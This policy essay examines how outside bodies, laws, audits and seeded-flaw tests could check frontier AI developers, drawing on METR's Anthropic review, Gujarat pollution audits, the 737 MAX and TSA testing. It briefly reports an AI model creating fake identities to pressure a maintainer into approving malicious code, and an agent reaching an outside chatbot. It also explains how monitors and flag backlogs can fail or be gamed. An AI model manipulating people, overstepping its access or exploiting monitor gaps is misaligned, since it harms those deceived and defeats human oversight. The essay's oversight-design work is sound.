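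An AI company could copy the secure funding and the binding rulings, but it would have to choose more carefully what the body rules on. A ruling about one chatbot answer would be as narrow as a ruling about one post, and no company is likely to grant a power as broad as judging whether a model is good for the world. Something in between seems feasible, such as a binding ruling on whether the company has answered its own reviewers' objections to a launch. The body would need access to the test results, and a deadline of perhaps two weeks so that it couldn't block a model by doing nothing.

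It would also have to rule before the launch, because a company can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, once it has published them. Meta, by contrast, can restore a post it wrongly deleted.

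## What do outside reviewers and regulators add?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote the rules for their own releases and can change them. Outside reviewers and regulators are harder to overrule only if the law gives them some power, and most current arrangements give them little.

| Arrangement | What the outsider can do | Current example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Read what the company has to publish | California's SB 53 | Binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
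| Audit | Check the company's claims | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company with unpublished data | METR at Anthropic | A promise that the company can withdraw |
| Licence | Keep a product off the market by not approving it | Aircraft and new drugs in the US | Selling without approval is unlawful |

### Laws that make companies publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, these developers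 must summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act also protects employees who report dangers.

No official has to approve any of this before a launch. But the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so promises in that document have legal force. The company decides how much of its release procedure to include. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

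New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban, the only part that could have stopped a launch.

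### Audits that nobody has to order

An auditor can find out whether a company's published account is true. California passed two laws in September 2026 that prepare for AI audits without requiring any. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on how it will select and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The bill's sponsor describes the scheme as voluntary, and assessors must remain independent of the companies they assess (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

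Under an early draft of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The enacted law has no such presumption, so a company with something to hide has little reason to invite an auditor. OpenAI said in a blog post quoted by CIO Dive that it would prefer a federal requirement.

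The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they can't find anyone qualified. They send the EU's AI Office a report by the time they release the model, but don't have to wait for a reply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to make them restrict or withdraw a model. Meta declined to sign the code, but the act still applies to it.

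### Evaluators inside, and licences

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the same month, advocated similar steps across the industry, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Because the accord isn't a statute, a company that sends its evaluators home breaks a promise but no law, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors home.

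A licensing rule bars an AI system from use until a regulator approves it. The United States already has such a rule for some medical devices, and the FDA has authorised more than a thousand that use AI. Since 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services offered to the public, and in practice the authorities decide whether a service may launch. They test for politically forbidden content, among other things, so anyone who proposes licensing elsewhere should explain how to stop officials from using it for censorship.

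The United States, Britain and the EU all allow companies to release a general-purpose frontier model without a licence. The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January. Britain wants to start with an agreement between governments. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Even if every G20 government signs, companies will have new duties only where a legislature writes the compact into law.

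### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims several times, under tighter restrictions, before it got a closer look. For its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the company's argument. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it redacted nothing.

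METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

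Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the contributions simply add, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

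The evaluators also learned how Anthropic's public account differed from its private one. In the public version of its August risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was defensible, but it would have left readers more reassured than the company's own researchers were. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But they thought it plausible that those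 models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, a judgement no outsider could have reached from the published report alone.

### What METR could not show or check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that it had drawn on redacted evidence, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

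METR's access for this study was narrower than Abdullahi (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although METR never asked to try the unreleased models.

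Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The only public figure is therefore Anthropic's own estimate, which covers a single week and is reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Dropping the check is awkward because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes computing power as one of three things to measure and says that outside evaluators would monitor such figures.

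Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Anyone worried about the pace of AI research should share that second concern. But these are reasons to keep the evidence from competitors, and they don't apply to an official with a duty of secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions in exchange for getting the report and suggests that Congress subpoena the rest. A better approach would be a standing rule under which evaluators file the full report with a public authority and publish the redacted one, much as bank supervisors keep their findings confidential but can still act on them.

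Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and Gyges thinks many of its evaluators would fail the independence rules for accountants. One member of the team that studied acceleration had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR warned that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

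Gyges is right about authority, but METR has been more independent than the argument predicts. It publicly rejected Anthropic's February reasoning and disagreed with the company again in November. Legal authority alone would not be enough. Silicon Valley Bank's government supervisors had every power that Gyges finds lacking, and they saw many of the bank's problems but were slow to force it to fix them. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it collapsed, according to the US Federal Reserve's own review (2023).

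### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR depends on Anthropic for access. Commercial auditors usually depend on their clients for money as well. The best evidence on how this payment affects their reports comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

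Gujarat required its more polluting plants to commission an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client. Researchers working with the state's pollution regulator randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. Under this system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures matched the engineers'.

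The engineers also measured pollution at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (the soot and dust in smoke), but the true share was 59%. They therefore missed at least 52 of every 59 violations, and suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit.

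Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them, so incompetence is an unlikely explanation for the false reports. The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

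The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. Still, the study was a randomised experiment that found a large effect on real pollution, which is much stronger evidence than anyone has for AI audits. California's agency could use it when deciding what "independent" means for AI assessors. A rule that an assessor may not own shares in the client would not fix the problem in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors.

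### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

In theory, a licence is the strongest of these arrangements. Boeing obtained one for the 737 MAX, but two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't examine every part of a new airliner, so US law lets it delegate some of the work. Under the system in place for the 737 MAX, Boeing selected and paid the employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The US transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

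The crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The early design could move the tail surface by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, where it relied on a single sensor. Key FAA officials didn't know how much the software had changed. Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed based on what it knew about the earlier version. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software repeatedly.

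The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in its 2020 final report that the FAA had delegated too much. Boeing's authorised employees knew things that the regulator needed and didn't pass them on. In 2012, for instance, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic, but the safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation regulators also found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough.

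Another committee, appointed by the transportation secretary, was less critical. It found that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was basically sound. Both conclusions can be true, because a regulator can follow its procedures and still not be told about an important change.

More expertise would not have been enough. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency could have grounded the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. Congress later required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for company managers to interfere with them.

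### Smoke, aircraft and models

A frontier model can change after a review, as MCAS did. A developer may fine-tune it, connect it to new tools or remove a safeguard that annoys customers, and each step may look too small to mention. An approval should therefore cover a particular version and use, and any significant change should reopen it. The FDA sensibly lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI describe in advance which changes they expect to make and how they will test them, then make those changes without a new application.

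AI regulators would find it harder to copy the pace of aircraft approval. Boeing applied for the MAX's approval in 2012 and received it in 2017, while AI companies release new models every few months. If a regulator took even one year, the models it licensed would be outdated, and companies would have a strong reason to keep their newest ones for internal use, which a release licence doesn't cover.

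The Gujarat method depends on measurements that an engineer can repeat. Particulates have an agreed unit and a legal limit, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. Back-checks should start with the parts of an AI audit that can be measured again, including benchmark scores, computing logs and the share of planted attacks that a monitor catches. Random assignment would also help less at first, because only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier models and they have different skills, but central payment doesn't require many auditors.

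A fund would not have solved METR's problem, though, because METR already works without a fee and still has to worry about access. Only a law requiring companies to admit the evaluator would remove that worry, and it would have to cover the scope of the work too. Otherwise a company could let the evaluators in and then cancel a check it would fail.

### What Amodei proposed in June and November

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding regulation modelled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million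 in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Penalties would rise with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations. Anthropic thinks Congress should override state laws on these risks only if it passes something at least as strong.

The proposal is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified it, whereas Anthropic's framework gives the government power to "block or deter" a deployment. If officials are slow or short of staff, the model is released. The framework also has each developer hire its own evaluator, as Gujarat's factories did, although it asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure that evaluators have funding.

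The November essay lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. Amodei would let the government block risky training as well as risky releases, and would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would cover internal use, which a release licence does not. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he considers it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

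### The charge of regulatory capture

People outside Anthropic responded coldly to the November plan, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to restrain. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account, argued that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Axios had predicted in June, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

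The worry that regulation favors large or leading companies has some basis. Suppose compliance costs every covered company $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, but 0.04% for one with $50 billion. A rule that slows everyone equally also favors whoever is ahead when it starts. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown.

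Start-ups below the revenue and spending thresholds would have no obligations under the June framework, which weakens the charge that it is meant to keep them out. The framework would most affect Anthropic and its large rivals, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the September call. Their support is ambiguous, because leading companies may share an interest in keeping others out. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check that, and it shouldn't decide how the proposal is judged, because a self-interested company can propose a good rule.

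Karpf draws a different lesson from Anthropic's commercial interest. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse, so he doesn't want the industry to police itself. The history of the 737 MAX supports him more than it supports Sacks. Boeing gained influence over its regulator because the FAA handed its own work to Boeing, and without a regulator, Boeing would have faced even fewer checks. Legislators who fear capture can write a law that has a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all large developers, scales the fees to revenue, and limits officials' freedom to take jobs at the companies they oversaw. If Anthropic opposed those clauses, Sacks's charge would look much stronger.

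### Do regulators know enough?

In his June essay, Amodei acknowledges the objection that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it may be too late to manage them easily. He says this is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, but argues that the risks are now definite enough to regulate. The objection still has force. The FAA misunderstood MCAS despite decades of experience with aircraft, and after eleven weeks working with Anthropic's data, METR's specialists could only narrow their estimate to between 1.3 and 3.

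Governments can, however, hire people who understand the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models. In one of its tests, according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Regulators may not need many people for this work. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks. A regulator that did the same at five companies four times a year would need 550 person-weeks, or about a dozen full-time staff. Studying several such questions would take several dozen people, roughly the size of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. They would be hard to hire because they could earn far more at the companies.

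Reviewers would also have to stay long enough to learn where to look. In another Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, but compliance rose only slightly. The extra, random inspections turned up fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves, because the officials knew which plants to suspect. Someone who has spent three years inside AI companies might similarly know to look at the date staff began using a model rather than at the launch announcement.

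A regulator also doesn't have to know as much as the company if the company has to make the case for release. In February, METR had to prove only that the report's evidence didn't support its conclusion, not that Anthropic's models were dangerous. Under a licensing law, the company would have to make its case for every release, and an unconvincing argument would delay the release. But a shortage of reviewers would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. The law would therefore need to set a deadline for the regulator and provide enough money to meet it. Otherwise, companies would soon offer to lend the regulator some of their own staff, as Boeing did.

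## How can anyone tell whether a check still works?

If a regulator asked the benefits agency to prove that its caseworkers review cuts carefully, the agency would probably send a policy, a stack of signed approvals and an approval rate. None of these would prove it. Suppose caseworkers approve 98% of the 6,000 cuts the software proposes each month. They might be refusing exactly the 2% that are wrong. But if 10% are wrong and tired caseworkers refuse one cut in 50 more or less at random, the approval rate is the same and about 588 of the 600 wrong cuts go through.

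Signatures don't prove that a check was done properly, either. In GAO's *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006), officials in two US states described laboratories whose records of periodic quality checks were all in the same handwriting and the same coloured ink, which made it doubtful that anyone had done the checks on the dates given. An inspector recalled a pathologist who had tidied up and signed about three months of records the night before an inspection.

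An ethics board can approve a study without checking its basic claims. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators sent three private boards a proposal to test a fictitious medical device on women recovering from surgery. The device matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in FDA guidance, and the paperwork falsely claimed FDA clearance. One board didn't check the FDA's public database, judged the device "probably very safe" and approved the study unanimously. Another asked for the results of the animal tests, and one of its employees later called the proposal "junk". The third voted unanimously to reject it. The investigators had chosen boards with light paperwork, so these results don't show how often boards in general would approve such a proposal. But before the investigators sent them a deliberately bad proposal, all three boards could have shown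 a regulator similar files.

### Planting errors on purpose

That was a small seeded-flaw test, in which a tester plants known errors in the work and counts how many the reviewers catch. At the benefits agency, the tester would first make up cases with mistakes the software really makes, such as late wages or a payslip that belongs to someone with the same name. Some should be easy to spot and others hard. The tester should also add correct cases that look similar, to count false alarms. There has to be a reliable way to withdraw a planted case after a caseworker approves it, so that nobody loses money. Anthropic managed this in its test of dangerous commands by changing only the text on the screen.

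Caseworkers can know that tests take place, as long as they don't know which cases are tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes how an inspection office at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, keeps its tests secret. Its undercover testers have cover stories about their travel and tell the airport's security director about a test only just before it starts. They test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because there is no reliable way to stop the news from spreading once screeners at one checkpoint know about a test. The office discards results from screeners who have encountered the same test item before. It has to write such exclusion rules before testing begins, so that no one can discard results just because they dislike them.

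Then the tester counts the misses. If caseworkers catch 150 of 300 planted errors, the miss rate is 50%. The tester can use that rate to estimate how many real errors go unseen. If the same caseworkers correctly refuse 300 cuts, and they catch about half of all errors, the software has probably made about 600 errors, and about 300 people are losing money they should have kept. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

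Finally, the tester has to correct for the effect of the test itself. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests plausibly overstate real detection, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The agency can estimate the overstatement by running a better-hidden test at a few offices. If the usual test gives a catch rate of 80% there and the hidden one gives 60%, the agency could multiply the usual results elsewhere by 0.75. This correction is rough, and the adjusted rates would still be too high if some caseworkers noticed the hidden test too.

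### What happened at airports and laboratories

Threat Image Projection, one of the TSA's two main ways of testing its screeners, adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot too few in a month have to take extra training. Grover (2016) told the Senate in *Aviation Security* that nearly 14% of airports reported no data from these tests in the 2013 fiscal year. Some of the data were missing because software problems had kept the feature switched off on new X-ray machines. The TSA had no process for noticing which airports' results were missing.

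In the other kind of test, people carry fake weapons or bombs through a checkpoint. Local TSA staff used to run most of these tests on their own colleagues. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and screeners did worse against the contractor's testers. GAO later compared tests by local staff with tests by headquarters staff, using about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the following six months. The two groups' results were close for checked baggage. At passenger checkpoints, local staff recorded higher detection rates in every six-month period, by more than the TSA's own standard allowed. GAO's auditors saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

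Airport screeners' true detection rates are secret. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover teams had got weapons or explosives past screeners 95% of the time, according to Good Morning America, which also cited a source who described the 2017 results as better. The public summary by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2017) confirms only that the tests found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures. The inspector general reached a similar conclusion about checked bags in *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022).

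Clinical laboratories that do more complex work must take a test in which they analyse samples whose contents they don't know, and an outside body grades the answers. Staff usually know which samples belong to the test, so they can take extra care, but they can't make up for a faulty method by tidying the paperwork. GAO found that between 1999 and 2003 the share of laboratories with repeated failures rose from 4.1% to 6.8% among those that the College of American Pathologists inspects, and from 6.6% to 7.8% among those of another large hospital accreditor. The federal regulator believed at the time that laboratory quality had improved since the early 1990s. Failures did fall at doctors' offices, but many of those had switched to simple procedures that exempted them from this test.

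The regulator's way of checking its inspectors was weaker. It often sent reviewers to a laboratory at the same time as the inspectors, and these joint visits rarely turned up a serious fault the inspectors had missed. Reviewers who came separately found more of these faults. GAO explains that inspectors may work more attentively when someone is watching them. A manager who checks a caseworker's work by sitting beside them for a morning will have the same problem.

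### How many tests are enough?

If reviewers miss a share *m* of a certain kind of flaw, the chance that they catch all *n* planted ones is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score can't rule out at 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, uses this rule to work out how many AI drafts someone must check before it is safe to stop checking. Lijo credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

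| Planted flaws, all caught | The miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a check is failing takes far fewer tests than showing that it works. If caseworkers miss 15 of 30 planted errors, their true miss rate is almost certainly above 30%, and the agency can act without waiting for another 270 tests. Pooling results across caseworkers also helps, but only in estimating the team's average. If seven caseworkers each catch all 30 of their planted errors, the 210 results put the team's average miss rate below about 1.4%, although any one caseworker could still be missing a tenth of errors.

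The rule covers only flaws like the ones in the test. A test with 300 copies of the late-wages error would show only whether caseworkers recognise late wages, not whether they recognise stolen identities. The top row of the table matters most for AI companies, because a committee that decides on a handful of releases a year will never face 300 planted flaws. Testing can show that such a committee approves almost anything, but not that it is reliable.

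### Errors that almost never happen

Reviewers also do worse when errors are rare, as people did in the visual-search experiment. A test that makes errors common for a day can hide this problem.

Lijo's model of checking suggests how large the effect could be. A reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there and *R* minutes to repair it, while an error that slips through costs *c* minutes later. If a share *q* of drafts contain an error, the best time to spend checking each one is

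κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

When the error rate is below *q*†, checking isn't worth the reviewer's time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q*† is about 0.85%. If one draft in ten is wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft and will catch about 92% of the errors. If one in 100 is wrong, she should spend about 50 seconds on each and, with the same skill, will catch only 15%. If a tester put errors in a tenth of the drafts and the reviewer noticed that errors had become common, the test would record a catch rate of 92% for someone who catches 15% in an ordinary week.

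This is a model, and real people won't calculate so neatly. Lijo tested part of it on an AI reviewer that compared drafts with company filings. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When they gave a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. The experiment tested only one AI model and isn't evidence about people, but companies increasingly use AI reviewers too.

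The obvious answer is to plant few errors. Suppose a better version of the benefits software gets 1% of its 6,000 monthly cuts wrong. Planting thirty errors a month would raise the share of wrong cases only from 1% to 1.5%, though the agency would need ten months to reach 300 tests. The planted errors would also help caseworkers stay alert, at least a little, by giving them something to find. The TSA concluded in 2017 that its projected images kept screeners vigilant, though they were of little use for designing training, according to the follow-up notes in GAO's *Aviation Security*. If an agency measures a good catch rate and then stops planting errors to save money, the catch rate may therefore fall.

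### Apollo Research's measures for AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues propose several numbers that AI companies could report to governments. One is the share of planted flaws, such as a code change that gives attackers a hidden way in, that get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent records to test the monitors that watch Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. No company has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

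Testing the whole chain makes sense because parts that each work fairly well can combine into a poor check. Suppose the monitors flag 90% of planted flaws, the software that ranks the flags passes 60% of those to a person, and the person recognises 80% of what arrives. People then catch only 43% of the planted flaws. The proposal counts flaws that "neither AI monitors nor human personnel identify", so a company could count a flaw as caught if a monitor flagged it and nobody opened the flag. The proposal needs tighter wording, so that a flaw counts as caught only when someone acts on it.

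It would also help to measure the time from an agent's action to the remedy in three parts: how long a monitor takes to flag the action, how long a person then takes to start reviewing the flag, and how long the fix takes after that. OpenAI disclosed an incident in which an agent had found a way to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Almost nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, so a report covering only how quickly people respond to flags would have missed it.

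Pistillo and colleagues also suggest watching for a backlog. If an incident produces 5,000 flags and people review 50 a week, as they do at Anthropic, clearing them takes nearly two years, even if the reviewers read nothing else. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. At 20 minutes a flag, 42 people could clear the backlog in a 40-hour week, and many of the flags might share one cause that somebody could stop without reading them all.

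The example also shows how the measure could fail. Anthropic's monitors already flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, so another 5,000 would be a 5% rise, and reviewers might go on reading their 50 without noticing. The company reports that reviews almost always happen within a week, but this covers only the transcripts that somebody reviews. To serve as an alarm, the measure has to include flags that nobody has opened and count how long each has waited so far.

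Pistillo and colleagues propose a test for decisions that a company reserves for humans. The company would give senior staff deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and report how many they override. An agent might propose to exempt a busy process from monitoring, citing a test that never took place. A board would learn much more from a single approval of that proposal than from a year of refusals, because there would be so few refusals. As with the caseworkers, some of the test proposals should be sound.

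### Other signs, and how people game them

Most organisations already hold data that can show, between tests, when a check may be failing. But once a manager's bonus depends on a number, people find ways to improve the number without improving the check, a tendency that economists call Goodhart's law.

| Indicator | Warning sign | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals on appeal | Appeals overturn many approved decisions | Make appealing harder, or give in before a ruling |
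| Refusals | Reviewers refuse almost nothing, although errors are common | Refuse a few harmless cases every week |
| Changes after an objection | Objections never alter a proposal | Put an obvious mistake in the draft and remove it when someone objects |
| Time per case | Reviewers finish faster than anyone could read the file | Leave the file open over lunch |
| Planted flaws caught | The share falls | Plant easy flaws, or warn the reviewers |
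| Time from action to remedy | The backlog grows | Close flags unread, or set the monitor to flag less |

Time per case is mainly useful for spotting reviews that were too quick. GAO noted in 1996 that some ethics boards spent only a minute or two on each review, which hardly seems long enough to read a study plan. But spending ten minutes on a file doesn't prove that anyone read it, and a manager who rewards speed may be rewarding neglect. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes a task, but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the errors she let through.

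A rise in complaints can also be a good sign. Complaints to the College of American Pathologists doubled after it made the laboratories it accredits display a poster explaining how to complain. This was presumably because more people knew how to complain, rather than because the laboratories had become worse. A target for reducing complaints would have given the College a reason to remove the posters.

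Counts of faults depend heavily on who counts them. In 2004, inspectors in South Carolina reported serious deficiencies at about a quarter of the laboratories they visited, while inspectors in six other states reported none. GAO attributed at least some of this gap to differences in how states inspected. Officials in one state preferred to record several minor faults instead of a serious one, because that let them use state penalties and avoid a slower federal process.

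Pairing indicators makes them harder to game. A caseworker can raise her catch rate by refusing more cuts, but then she will also refuse more of the correct ones that the tester planted. A company can shorten its response time by flagging less, but then more planted flaws will get past the monitor. Keeping the stakes low for individuals also helps. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) recounts how the ethics board that approved GAO's fake device agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and then closed. That seems fair for a business that sold a safety review it didn't do. But caseworkers who could lose their jobs over a few planted cases would soon put their effort into spotting the tests.

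### Who should run the tests and see the results

The airport results and the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat are both good arguments for keeping tests away from the managers whose performance they measure. Even outside testers need protection from leaks. In 2009 the homeland security inspector general reported that a message on a TSA network had described its undercover testers, including that they were travelling as a couple. A senior TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general about the leak, according to Defense Daily.

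Pistillo and colleagues want outside bodies, government assessors or both to examine what AI companies report. Outsiders may not know which flaws are realistic, so it would make sense for employees to suggest flaws and for an outside evaluator to choose which to plant and when. Someone must also keep a list of every planted flaw and remove each one afterwards, because attackers could use a backdoor left in a company's code.

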